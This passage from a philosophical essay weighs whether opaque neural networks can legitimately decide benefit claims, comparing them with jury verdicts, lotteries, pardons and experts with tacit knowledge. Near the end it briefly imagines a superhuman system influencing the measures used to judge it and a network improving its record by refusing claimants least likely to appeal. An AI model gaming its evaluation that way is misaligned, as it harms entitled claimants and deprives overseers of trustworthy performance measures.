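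People's views also depend on the field. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two British citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who discussed the trade-off. The jurors cared less about explanations in health care than in other fields, where they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Those who favoured accuracy mentioned the effect of decisions on people and the efficiency of services. Those who favoured explanations said these could show people how to improve their prospects and help them find and correct biases in the system. The difference between fields roughly fits the comparison of diagnosis with other decisions.

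Explanations also make people more willing to accept an unfavourable result. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some learned how the system worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. Confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the system worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

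These results are a reason for caution, though courts might welcome them. The participants could not know whether the imagined ruling was right. If explanations discourage appeals against wrong rulings as much as appeals against right ones, more mistakes will stand. People can also base their beliefs on false information. Nussberger and colleagues recall that when a scheme for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". It was a fairly simple formula that someone had written by hand.

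So perceived legitimacy can't show that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu make a similar point about morality in general, noting that slavery was wrong however many people supported it. They think surveys should be a starting point for moral reasoning, which may then correct what people say.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy and argues that it deserves more attention than this suggests. He thinks a perfectly benevolent AI system could still cause a political crisis because the public could not see who had made its rules or why. Social media, his main example, gave far more people the means to speak, but the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech. For Abiri, opacity damages legitimacy even if every output is accurate. If explaining every output is impossible,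 he suggests publishing stable principles for the system, sending short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and giving people a prompt and impartial second look.

Abiri has a good practical argument, since people are less likely to cooperate with an authority they do not accept. But people may not withhold acceptance as he expects, given that Nussberger's participants were willing to trade explanations for accuracy. He could reply that the participants were judging imaginary systems and had not lost anything themselves.

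Abiri's own evidence also shows why people's acceptance is not enough. He cites research in China which found that legal form, such as rules and regular procedures, made people see online censorship as more legitimate, even though no independent courts protected their rights. He warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules and hold consultations that change nothing. To prevent this, he requires credible public representation and reviewers who can overturn decisions. A censored public might be satisfied without these safeguards, so to defend them he needs a standard that does not depend on what the public believes.

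## Juries, lotteries and other decisions accepted without reasons

An English jury can convict a defendant of murder, an American president can pardon one prisoner and not another, and a computer can pick at random who gets a visa, all without explaining the result. These practices have their critics, but few people think that the lack of reasons alone makes them illegitimate. If the majority is right, premise 1 of the numbered argument is false as it stands, because somebody can legitimately make a consequential decision about a person without owing her reasons. The welfare agency might then argue that its network is legitimate too. That depends on what protects people in each of these practices in the absence of reasons.

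### Why juries stay silent

Jurors in common-law countries, whose legal systems grew out of England's, usually announce only "guilty" or "not guilty", and are often not allowed to say more. In 1670 an English court fined jurors for acquitting two Quaker preachers. One juror, Edward Bushell, went to prison rather than pay, and a higher court ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdicts. Jurors who don't have to justify their verdicts can acquit someone the government wants convicted.

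In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), a European Court of Human Rights case about jury verdicts given without reasons, the Irish government argued that such verdicts go together with confidential deliberations, and that jurors speak more frankly in private.

Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, adds that twelve people may be unable to agree on common reasons. Suppose four jurors are sure of a burglar's guilt because of a fingerprint, four because of a witness, and four because he lied about where he had been. All twelve vote to convict, but whichever reason the foreman wrote down would not have convinced eight of them. Schauer also compares the jury to the secret ballot, since in both cases outsiders normally have no business evaluating why people voted as they did.

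### How an accused person can understand a bare verdict

Richard Taxquet stood trial in Liège in 2003, with seven other people, for the murder of a Belgian politician. The trial lasted more than two months. The jury answered 32 questions, four of them about whether Taxquet was guilty of murder and attempted murder and whether he had acted with premeditation. Those four questions were worded in general terms that were the same for every defendant. The jury answered yes to all four, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

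He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Grand Chamber of 17 judges held that the Convention does not require jurors to give reasons. But it also held that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict, which it called "a vital safeguard against arbitrariness". The trial judge can help by instructing the jurors on the law and the evidence and by asking them precise questions, and the court also considers whether the accused can appeal. In the French trial of Maurice Papon, the jury answered 768 questions, and the court had earlier accepted that these answers made up for the lack of reasons.

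Taxquet had little of this. The indictment did not identify the evidence against him, and he had no ordinary right of appeal. He could not tell what part the jury thought he had played, or whether it had believed an anonymous informer who had told the police that Taxquet was pressing for the murder. Investigators testified that the informer was not one of the defendants, but in 2006 a defendant said on television that he had been the informer and that the Belgian state had paid him. The judges ruled unanimously that the trial had been unfair.

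The ruling weakens premise 2, because a verdict can be fair even if the jurors never state their reasons. But the duty behind premise 2 remains, since the convicted person must still be able to work out from the trial why the jury convicted him. An agency that relies on the example of juries therefore has to show that a claimant could work out why its network refused her claim.

Later rulings show how loosely judges can apply this test. By 2016 the European Court of Human Rights had found violations in 12 more French and Belgian cases. That year, in *Lhermitte v. Belgium*, it considered the conviction of a woman who had killed her five children. The dispute was over whether she had been responsible for her actions, since she admitted killing them. Three psychiatrists originally thought she had been, but after new letters came to light, all three concluded during the trial that a severe mental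 disturbance had left her unable to control herself. The jury convicted her without explaining why it disagreed with them.

Ten of the 17 judges thought the defendant could understand the verdict. Her state of mind had been central to the hearing, and the judgment on her sentence mentioned her determination and her cold-blooded manner. The seven dissenters objected that the questions to the jury were standard ones, and that the indictment was written before the psychiatrists changed their minds.

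The sentencing judgment in Lhermitte v. Belgium resembles a post hoc explanation of the guilty verdict, because professional judges drafted it after the verdict and had not attended the deliberations on guilt. The majority of the European Court of Human Rights accepted it partly because the jurors had sat with the judges to decide the sentence and could tell the judges what they thought. Nobody can consult a neural network in that way, so a similar account of its result would need some other check on its accuracy.

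Verdicts without reasons are also harder for other courts to review. In *Okropiridze v. Georgia* (2023), the prosecution had used a video statement from a witness who was abroad and whom the defence never got to question. The European Court of Human Rights noted that it was difficult to decide which evidence had been decisive, since the jury had given no reasons and the appeal judgment did not discuss how much weight the statement had carried.

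### Juries that have to give reasons

When the court decided Taxquet's case, ten European countries had traditional juries. Only Spain and Switzerland, where the canton of Geneva still had a jury, required juries to give reasons. Jimeno-Bulnes (2007) quotes the Spanish statute, which requires "a succinct explanation of the reasons" why jurors accepted or rejected particular facts. A Spanish jury lists the facts it considers established and those it doesn't, gives its verdict, and then states the evidence it relied on.

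*The Case for Reasoned Criminal Trial Verdicts* (Lippke, 2009) argues that reasons would let defendants check whether the court had respected their procedural rights, and that giving reasons can be seen as a condition of using political power legitimately. *Should Juries Give Reasons for Their Verdicts* (Thaman, 2011) suggests that some form of justification might reduce the number of innocent people in the United States who receive long sentences or the death penalty on flawed evidence. *Twelve Angrier Men* (Curci, 2019) proposes that jurors reach their verdict alone and then, to spare them the drafting, ask a legally trained court officer to help them express their reasons. The trial judge and appeal courts could review those reasons.

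Opponents of requiring juries to give reasons doubt that jurors could do it. Solicitors Journal's *Quixotic endeavours* observes that silence makes verdicts final and saves untrained people from writing decisions that can survive an appeal. Judge Jebens, who agreed with the result in Taxquet's case, wrote separately that requiring reasons would undermine the existence of the jury system. He also doubted the value of a new Belgian law under which judges helped jurors write their reasons after the vote, because the judges had not taken part in the deliberations and might not convey what the jurors thought. Belgium changed the law again in 2016, so judges now join the discussion of guilt, though only the jurors vote.

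The worry that laypeople cannot write reasons looks exaggerated. Spanish juries write them, and Geneva changed its law in 1992 to make juries explain their verdicts when this was needed to understand them, then kept its juries until 2011. These examples do not show that juries reach better verdicts when they have to explain them. The argument from Bushell's case is also weaker than it seems, because a rule could require reasons only for convictions and leave jurors free to acquit whomever they liked without explanation. English juries are under no immediate pressure to change. In the Taxquet litigation, a smaller panel demanded precise reasons for every answer, but two senior English judges thought that the Grand Chamber had later removed the danger, according to Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury*. However, according to an article summarised by the ECHR Blog (2011), remarks in the final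 judgment could still threaten the unreasoned verdict.

### What a reason commits an institution to

Schauer explains why an institution might prefer not to give reasons even when it has good ones. In the later book, which builds on his article *Giving Reasons* (1995), he starts from the fact that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. If a clerk refuses a claim because the medical letter is over a year old, he implies that he will refuse other claims with letters that old unless something distinguishes them, and people will rely on that. Schauer therefore compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other considerations can outweigh the promise, but whoever wants to depart from it must justify doing so.

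Nobody can foresee all the cases that a reason covers. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying houses because of their race, reasoning that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when a court enforces it. Applied consistently, that reason would also cover a racist condition in a will, or a shopkeeper who calls the police to remove customers because of their race. The Court proved unwilling to apply it that far. A court that gives a narrow reason, or none, keeps its freedom to decide later cases as they arise.

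The freedom to decide without giving reasons has drawbacks. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, list constraining judges' discretion among the goals of written reasons, which are also expected to make judges think more carefully.

An agency that uses a neural network will give identical files the same result as long as nobody changes the network, which is more than a clerk can guarantee. But it cannot tell people what it will do with files that differ slightly from theirs, so they have nothing to rely on. When it retrains the network, even an identical file may get a different result.

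Courts also withhold reasons when they have too many cases to explain every decision. In the year beginning in October 2006, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions after argument. It normally tells the other petitioners only that it has denied their petitions, and lawyers may not cite a denial as a precedent. These petitioners have usually had a decision from at least one other court, though Schauer notes that crowded American appeal courts now decide many cases without an opinion too.

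A refusal without reasons is easier to defend when somebody has already dealt with the person's arguments. In *Rusishvili v. Georgia* (2022), a man convicted of murder had chosen a jury over a judge. The European Court of Human Rights held that he had not given up his right to understand the verdict by choosing a jury, but that the trial and the available appeal made up for the jury's lack of reasons. It still ruled against Georgia because the appeal court had refused to hear him without explaining why his complaints failed. No court had answered his complaint that he had been denied the lawyer he wanted. Similarly, if a neural network refuses a claim and a tribunal then declines in one line to hear an appeal, nobody has dealt with the claimant's arguments.

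Voters also decide without giving reasons, and the secret ballot makes it hard to bribe or threaten them. John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot because he thought a vote is a trust that people should exercise in public. His argument is stronger for members of parliament, who usually vote openly. An ordinary voter has very little power over any other person, while the agency has complete control over whether a claimant gets her benefit.

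In *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a prisoner serving a life sentence had no constitutional right to learn why the board had refused to shorten it. A court had already convicted and sentenced him, and he was asking the board for mercy, to which nobody is entitled. That makes a refusal without reasons easier to accept, but it does not excuse a governor who sells pardons or refuses them because of race. The same reasoning does not apply to a disability claimant, who says that the law entitles her to benefits.

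Arbitrators sometimes decide without reasons as well, but they do so because both sides have agreed to it.

### Lotteries, which have no reasons to hide

Someone who loses a lottery can ask why the organisers used one, and the organisers should have an answer. They can justify only the procedure, though, because there is no reason they could give her why her number did not come up.

The political theorist Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that the point of a lottery is to keep reasons out of the choice. A fair draw prevents anyone from winning through bribery, friendship or prejudice, but it also excludes good reasons. Lotteries are therefore suitable when the remaining candidates have equally strong claims, or when nobody can be trusted to apply good reasons without letting in bad ones.

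Under a 1990 law, the United States has offered up to 55,000 "diversity" visas a year to people from countries that send it relatively few immigrants. Applicants need a secondary education or some experience of skilled work, and a computer picks entries at random. Congress could give reasons for each of these rules, and citizens could argue about them, but nobody could give a reason why one qualified nurse won and another lost. The loser has not been judged less deserving.

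In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results of a draw after about 22,000 people had learned that they had won. Because of a computer error, more than 90 per cent of the winners had applied in the first two days of a month-long entry period. A lottery needs little explanation because everyone knows what a fair result should look like, and in this case a count of the winners was enough to reveal the fault. A count of the agency's refusals might show that many claimants from one hospital lost, but not whether they were less disabled than other claimants.

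Schools use lotteries more narrowly. Since 2008 Brighton, in southern England, has drawn lots when too many families within a catchment area want the same secondary school. Until then, places often went to the children who lived closest, which favoured parents who could afford to live nearby. Some children still get priority for published reasons, such as having a brother or sister at the school, and the lottery decides only among the rest. People do not accept lotteries for deciding who committed a burglary or who is too ill to work, because these questions have right answers.

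### What an opaque model would need instead

Several things take the place of reasons in these practices, often in combination.

| Substitute for reasons | Practices that rely on it | Main danger it reduces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement by peers | Juries | Officials using the courts against their opponents |
| Equal chances | Lotteries | Favouritism and prejudice |
| Many independent deciders | Juries, elections | One person's bias settling everything |
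| Rarity | Pardons | Exceptions replacing the ordinary rules |
| Review | Jury trials, refusals of appeal | Mistakes that nobody corrects |
| An author who can be held to account | Pardons | Corrupt use of personal power |

A network cannot be the claimant's peer as a juror can, because jurors live under the laws they apply and could be defendants themselves. The agency could ask a panel of citizens to approve its network, which would give the public some control, but the panel would be judging the system and not her claim. The network also does not give claimants equal chances as a lottery does, because a claimant gets the same figure every time she applies if nothing in her file changes.

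Independence is harder to judge. Suppose that five juries in every 100 are prejudiced against people from a certain district. Of 100 defendants from that district, about five will face a prejudiced jury. Now suppose that the agency's only network has a 5 per cent chance of having the same prejudice. On average it also harms five people in 100, but it will harm either all 100 or none. Using twelve networks would help little if they all learned from the same old records, since they would probably share many of their mistakes. Still, an auditor may notice the pattern left by a uniform fault, while five prejudiced juries scattered over several years may never be discovered.

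An agency buys a neural network to decide many cases cheaply, so the network's decisions will not be rare. A minister can answer for adopting the network, but did not choose to refuse a particular claimant and so can defend only the system. A president who pardons a friend, by contrast, can be asked about that pardon.

Review is the easiest substitute for an agency to provide, as long as the reviewer can reach his own decision and explain it. The Taxquet judgment also suggests how to design the first decision. Instead of using the network to produce one figure, the agency could use it to answer each of the ten questions in the points score, then add up the points. Like Papon's 768 questions, these would show the person affected where she lost. The answers would still come without reasons, but she would know which finding to challenge and what evidence to collect. Unlike a LIME list, the answers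 would actually determine the result. The agency would lose any accuracy gained by letting the network weigh the whole file freely.

### The reply that a model at least has grounds

A defender of an opaque neural network can use lotteries to argue for it. A lottery selects people at random, whereas the network selects them on grounds that usually track who deserves the benefit, even if nobody can say what those grounds are. On this argument, people who accept a procedure that has no reasons should be happier with one whose reasons are good but hidden.

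Lottery organisers can be silent about the result because they have no reasons to disclose. A network that ranks claimants may have relied on something, such as which hospital wrote a claimant's letter, that would give her a strong complaint if she knew about it. The network has also ranked her below other people because of something in her file, whereas losing a visa lottery implies no judgement of the applicant. Kyle Behm's "red" score was hurtful as well as damaging because it seemed to be a judgement about him.

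The reply is also mistaken about what people accept. They accept lotteries only among people with equal claims, so the agency could not legitimately have used a coin toss to identify disabled people. The network should therefore be compared with the clerk and the points score, not with a coin toss.

Juries are a better example for the defender, since jurors do have grounds but keep them hidden, and some of those grounds are probably bad. But people accept a jury's verdict as part of a whole trial, in which the defendant hears the evidence, his lawyer questions the witnesses, and the judge keeps out material that the jurors should not consider. The agency could copy the judge by removing the hospital's name from every file before the network reads it. However, a network can often infer what was removed from what remains, such as the wording of a hospital's standard letters, and jurors are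 much less likely to do so.

### Drawing lots among near-equals

An agency could use a model to score applicants and a lottery to choose among those whose scores are too close to separate. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness often requires this kind of randomness. Some research funders already do something similar with human scores. In 2022 the British Academy began drawing lots among applications for small grants that its assessors had judged good enough to fund.

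Suppose a training scheme has 100 places. A network scores 80 applicants clearly above the rest, and the next 60 have scores so close that their order would change if the agency retrained it. The agency admits the 80 and draws lots among the 60 for the other 20 places, so each has a one-in-three chance. If the 20 highest-scoring of the 60 would have finished the course 62 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for all 60, the lottery produces 0.4 fewer graduates on average. This small loss is worth accepting to avoid treating meaningless differences in score as real.

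Separate draws also make it less likely that the same person loses everywhere. If ten schemes use the same network and the same cut-off, an applicant just below it loses all ten times. If each scheme instead holds its own draw and gives her a one-in-three chance, her probability of losing all ten is (2/3)¹⁰, or a little under 2 per cent.

However, the draw protects her only if she is in it. If the network takes off ten points because of her hospital, and the draw includes only people within two points of the cut-off, the penalty may keep her out. A draw is also wrong for the disability benefit, because every claimant who meets the conditions is entitled to the money, and the agency would knowingly refuse some of them. It would do better to send the close cases to a clerk.

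An applicant who loses the draw can be told honestly that it was chance. One who never got into it will want to know why, even when places really are scarce. The British Academy's assessors could tell her because they have read her proposal, but the agency would know only that the network gave her a lower score.

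## Trusting experts who cannot explain themselves, and obeying them

Hatcheries sort chicks by sex because only the females will lay eggs. Skilled sexers sort about 1,000 an hour and are right more than 98 per cent of the time. Philosophers often repeat the story that sexers cannot say what they are looking at. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he pointed out that people know more than they can tell, as when someone recognises a friend's face in a crowd without knowing how. A hatchery manager is sensible to rely on a good sexer. If it is just as sensible to rely on a judgement about a person that nobody can explain, premise 2 of the numbered argument is too demanding.

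The story that expert chick sexers cannot explain how they tell males from females is partly a legend. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar told novices which small structure to look for and how its shape differs between the sexes, and the novices' accuracy on a set of difficult photographs rose from about 60 to 84 per cent. Experts who cannot explain a skill may just not have met anyone who has studied it properly. The hatchery manager also learns within weeks whether the sexer was right, because the birds grow up, and the chicks are not owed an explanation.

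### Belief without understanding

Laypeople depend on experts even when the experts can explain themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that someone can have good reasons for a belief without having the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think that somebody else has it. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, who had to trust one another because none of them could have checked the whole experiment. Similarly, the disability claimant probably can't check a consultant's explanation of a scan. She believes it because she has grounds for thinking that consultants know their job.

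Premise 2 already allows for this, since an adviser may understand the reasons on the claimant's behalf. In Hardwig's example, the evidence is spread among 99 people, whereas no group of people has the evidence for an inscrutable network's output.

Medicine provides closer precedents. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London uses cases like this to argue for opaque AI, and Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, tries to answer him. London thinks doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why, because medicine understands its subject much less well than structural engineering does. Theories about why a treatment should work have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop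 the disease returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. London therefore puts careful testing ahead of explanation.

His argument is strong against anyone who wants a full account of the mechanism, but a doctor who prescribes lithium can still name the illness, describe what happened to similar patients in trials, and compare the alternatives. The patient can refuse the drug or stop taking it if it doesn't help. When an opaque system makes the diagnosis, the doctor can no longer give part of that explanation, and a claimant cannot opt out of an agency's decision to refuse a benefit.

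Chan thinks doctors owe patients explanations even when the AI is reliable, but allows two exceptions, for patients in desperate need and for systems that work like a spellchecker, whose suggestions a doctor can confirm independently. The spellchecker exception doesn't help much with a superhuman system. If a doctor can confirm every answer herself, the system may save her time, but it doesn't add any judgement she lacks.

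Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a philosophical basis for relying on testing. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Most people, for example, trust their eyesight without knowing how it works. For computer systems, the evidence of reliability includes checks against known results, stability when the inputs change slightly, the successes and failures of earlier systems, and expert opinion. A system can do well on all of these without being transparent.

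Durán and Jongsma do not conclude that doctors should do whatever a reliable system suggests. A doctor may be justified in believing that a tumour is malignant and still have to decide with the patient whether to operate. Critics questioned them about this gap between belief and action, and in *Response to our reviewers* they considered whether reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

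These examples suggest that a good record can justify acting on the judgement of experts who cannot explain themselves, so an equally good record can also justify acting on an opaque AI system. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* adds that critics may be holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are.

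But a system with an excellent record of prediction can still be dangerous to use. In a well-known American case, a neural network with such a record predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that had used the network to decide whom to send home could have killed people.

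### What experts have besides a good record

An experienced nurse would know why the asthma patients did well, because she has seen what happens to them. Experts live among the people they judge, and they often have the background knowledge to notice when a rule has stopped making sense. This shared background also makes their mistakes easier to anticipate. A claimant can guess that a tired clerk might overlook the last page of a long letter, but she cannot guess what might mislead a network.

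A language model is more like the nurse than a fraud score is. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and could probably suggest intensive care as the explanation if given a description of the pneumonia data. It has never been ill or lived on benefits, but many clerks haven't lived on benefits either. Whether to believe a system should depend on whether it handles unusual cases as well as the expert does, and an agency can test that by giving both the same unusual files.

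Most experts can also answer questions, unlike the legendary chick-sexer. Older prediction software could not answer questions, but by 2026 a claimant could question a language model at length and easily verify some of its answers. If it replies that the file contains no letter from her consultant, she can check the file. She cannot do the same if it replies that it gave the letter little weight because the doctor had not examined her, since that reply is a new output and may not describe what produced the refusal.

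Doctors can lose their licences, and clerks can lose their jobs. Penalties do not deter a network, though the people who sell or use it can be penalised, as Uber was. The threat of a large fine gives a company a reason to test its system thoroughly, but it does not make the system examine a particular file more closely. This difference between people and networks matters less than it seems if the network's work does not suffer from fatigue or carelessness, but it matters more when somebody has to answer for a refusal, because the company will point to its average results.

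Experts also disagree with one another. A patient can get a second opinion, and officials sometimes object to what their colleagues are doing. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes government agencies as places where officials with different views and incentives contest decisions, and argues that a liberal state depends on this capacity for resistance. The American constitution deliberately makes power hard to use, but its drafters assumed that the resistance would come from human beings. If a minister tells 500 clerks to refuse every claim from one district, some of them will object, work slowly or call a journalist, whereas a neural network will apply the instruction by the next morning.

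AI systems in 2026 only partly meet this condition. An agency can get something like a second opinion by buying models from several companies and referring their disagreements to a person, although models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. The agency can also instruct a model to object to unlawful orders, but it can later delete that instruction, which it could not do with a clerk's conscience.

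The remaining difference, which Peters stresses, is that people tend to live up to the reasons they profess. Some of the evidence comes from experiments. In one, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice and explained a choice they had not made. Critics of human transparency often cite this result. But when the researchers later showed them the same two faces again, they tended to choose the one they had defended. In another study, people who had mistakenly endorsed a political view opposed to their own often still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

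Peters also points out that an expert's intuition often began as conscious reasoning. A junior doctor follows explicit rules about chest pain until she no longer has to think about them, and she may eventually forget why she is so sure. Her judgement is now opaque, but it grew out of reasons that other doctors had examined. But training can pass on prejudices in the same way, so an origin in conscious reasoning makes expert intuition trustworthy only where the training was sound.

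Software such as LIME lacks both of these features. A program might class a prisoner as dangerous because of his ethnicity, while LIME reports that it did so because of his age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The program would still go on using ethnicity. A developer could force the program to follow its published explanations, but it would then lose some of the accuracy that led people to choose it.

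If an agency instructs a language model to refer to its earlier reasons, the agency is enforcing consistency, as a supervisor would with a forgetful clerk. The agency could test whether this works by changing one fact in a file and checking whether the recommendation changes as the stated reasons imply.

None of these differences shows that it is irrational to believe an opaque system with a good record, though some are reasons to find out more about the record. Sanctions, disagreement and professed reasons matter mostly for keeping powerful people under control.

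### Knowing better and being in charge

A dentist knows better than her patients what they should eat, but she has no authority to punish them for eating something else. The political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy (Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument that Estlund wanted to resist. The argument is that some political questions have right answers, whatever procedure people use to settle them, and some people are better than others at finding those answers, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if the people who know best make them.

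Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy" and rejects it even if such people exist. He argues that whoever uses coercive power must be able to justify it to the people subject to it, in terms they can understand and could reasonably accept, and that "we know best" does not meet that standard.

Danaher applies the same test to "algocracy", his word for government in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. He compares algocracy to an Amazon warehouse, where software puts each product wherever there is space and workers need its directions to find anything. They understand that the purpose is efficiency, but no human could keep track of the arrangement. He fears that public administration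 could become like the warehouse through a series of improvements that each seemed worth making.

Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than a system's purpose, because treating people as equals means letting them examine the factors that make the system work, though not every technical detail. A tax authority would therefore have to do more than say that its software looks for the people most likely to evade tax. This standard seems too high for some accepted institutions, since an English defendant cannot examine what persuaded the jury. But she can hear the evidence, and Danaher could say that this is the kind of understanding he means.

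Danaher does not recommend scrapping the systems. Tax authorities are short of staff, and software can find patterns of evasion that officials would miss. It might also be fairer. He cites the law professor Tal Zarsky, who suspects that some members of a privileged majority dislike automated profiling because they could count on human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into software, but he accepts that any gain in fairness should be weighed against the loss of understanding.

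Danaher is pessimistic about the remedies. A human reviewer cannot review a system that nobody can interpret. If experts can interpret it, ordinary people depend on the experts, which brings back the problem Estlund described. Danaher also considers giving everybody an AI assistant to interpret the other systems, which sounded futuristic in 2016 but no longer does. He worries that people would have to defer to their assistants. In chess teams that combined people with computers, top players could be poor partners because they overruled the computer too readily. A claimant might likewise come to depend on her own assistant instead of the agency's system. That would still be an improvement if the assistant worked for her, since people without legal knowledge have long relied on lawyers in this way.

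Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that Danaher connects opacity to illegitimacy too simply. Volkov thinks opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading officials to violate the public's rights or fail in their obligations. This fits the disability case well. The claimant is wronged because she can't appeal properly or because the agency has ignored evidence it had to consider, and opacity is serious because it leads to such wrongs and hides them.

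Volkov goes further and argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties, so critics need a new basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate. But Parliament gave the power to the agency, which keeps its duties whatever equipment it uses. A council that let broken scales decide who got food would still be to blame, even though scales have no obligations. Volkov's point would be a problem if the network governed on its own.

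Estlund's point therefore shows only that an agency cannot claim authority merely because its network is accurate. An agency that already has authority from a statute makes no such claim. Showing that it lacks authority would take a further argument, like Lazar's, that an agency loses the authority it had by using an inscrutable network.

### Authority earned by results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority seems to favour an accurate but opaque decision-maker. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate for a person if she does better at what she already has reason to do by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. Suppose that a farmer's cattle may have a contagious disease. He has good reason to stop it spreading, and a government vet knows far more than he does about how it spreads. He is more likely to stop it if he follows her orders,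 so they bind him even if he doesn't understand them. Raz also recognised that in some matters, such as choosing a spouse, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

This account explains better why the clerk should follow the network than why the claimant should accept the result. The clerk's job is to give the benefit to people who qualify. In the earlier example the network made far fewer mistakes than the clerks, so a clerk who has no special information does his job better by deferring. The claimant, however, has asked for money she believes the law owes her, not for help in doing something she already has reason to do. As a citizen she has some reason to want the fund to go to the right people. That may give her a reason to put up with an accurate system, but a much weaker one than the farmer has to listen to the vet.

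Lazar makes authority depend on being able to explain decisions, so a good record would not be enough. Raz's and Lazar's views differ most where results are easy to measure. If a water company's opaque software prevented twice as many floods as its engineers did, Raz's view would make the software's instructions to close a sluice binding on the staff, while Lazar would still ask who could explain them to the people living downstream.

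Philip Pettit's objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as not having a master, even a kind one. A slave whose owner never interferes with him is still unfree, because the owner could interfere whenever he liked. State power avoids this objection only if citizens share control over it equally and can contest what it does. By Pettit's standard, even a perfectly benevolent and accurate ruler dominates people who cannot control it.

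Pettit's objection does not strictly require anybody to understand the ruler. Parliament could control an inscrutable network quite well by setting its budget, limiting its use and switching it off after bad results. It might even control the network better than it controls a department of stubborn civil servants. But this doesn't much help a claimant contest a single refusal, because she must be able to tell when the agency is treating her arbitrarily. An independent tribunal that decided her case afresh and gave reasons could let her do that, even if the network gave none. Pettit's view therefore supports strong rights of appeal more clearly than it supports a ban on inscrutable systems.

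### When nobody can match the judge

Rost argues that all these theories assume what he calls cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. The theories require citizens to be able to follow a public justification, notice when power has become arbitrary, and assess whether an authority's results are good. Rost tests the assumption by imagining a superhuman system with a limited constitutional role, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override the system, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it sincerely tries to do its job.

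Rost distinguishes between opacity, which better research tools might remove, and incomprehensibility, which would remain even if people could inspect every step. COMPAS was opaque only because its owner kept it secret, while a superhuman system might reason in ways that no human could follow. Rost thinks people should expect this, because a system that confined itself to human reasoning would lose the advantage people wanted it for. That is probably too strong, since a system could be superhuman by considering far more evidence than any person could read, in steps that are each ordinary.

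Rost thinks the most serious change is that safeguards that normally fail separately would fail together. A central bank may be vague about its reasoning, but legislators can still see the inflation figures, question the governor and appoint a different one. If they could not judge the bank's performance, none of these powers would help them much. Rost adds that an authority that is not a person cannot be replaced in the way an official can. But an agency can replace a network more easily than it can dismiss a civil servant, and its main difficulty would be finding another network as good.

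Someone could object that Rost took his standards from democratic theory, so any superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and he admits that the ruler's failures may reveal limits in the theories as well as in the ruler itself.

Rost regards Raz's account as the most promising route to legitimacy for such a system, because people need only assess its record. But he sees obstacles to assessing it. The system's decisions change the world, so nobody can easily tell what would have happened without it. It may also be able to foresee and influence the measures people use to judge it. And if it understands better than anyone whether those measures reflect what people care about, people would need its help to judge it.

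People can often work out what would have happened without a system even if they don't understand how it works. For example, a government can introduce it in some randomly chosen towns and compare them with the others. Misleading measures are harder to deal with, and they can cause problems even when a system does not have superhuman intelligence. If the welfare agency counts a refusal as a mistake only when a tribunal overturns it, a network that learns to minimise mistakes could improve its record while making worse decisions, by refusing the people who are least likely to appeal.

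The agency could instead ask auditors to decide the claims again, and it is natural to assume that auditors who are worse than the network cannot assess it. This is not always true. If the network gets a share *e* of claims wrong, and the auditors independently get a share *a* wrong, they will disagree about a share

*a* + *e*(1 − 2*a*)

of yes-or-no claims. As long as the auditors are right more than half the time, a worse network will disagree with them more often. Mediocre judges can therefore rank better ones, provided that their mistakes are unrelated to the network's.

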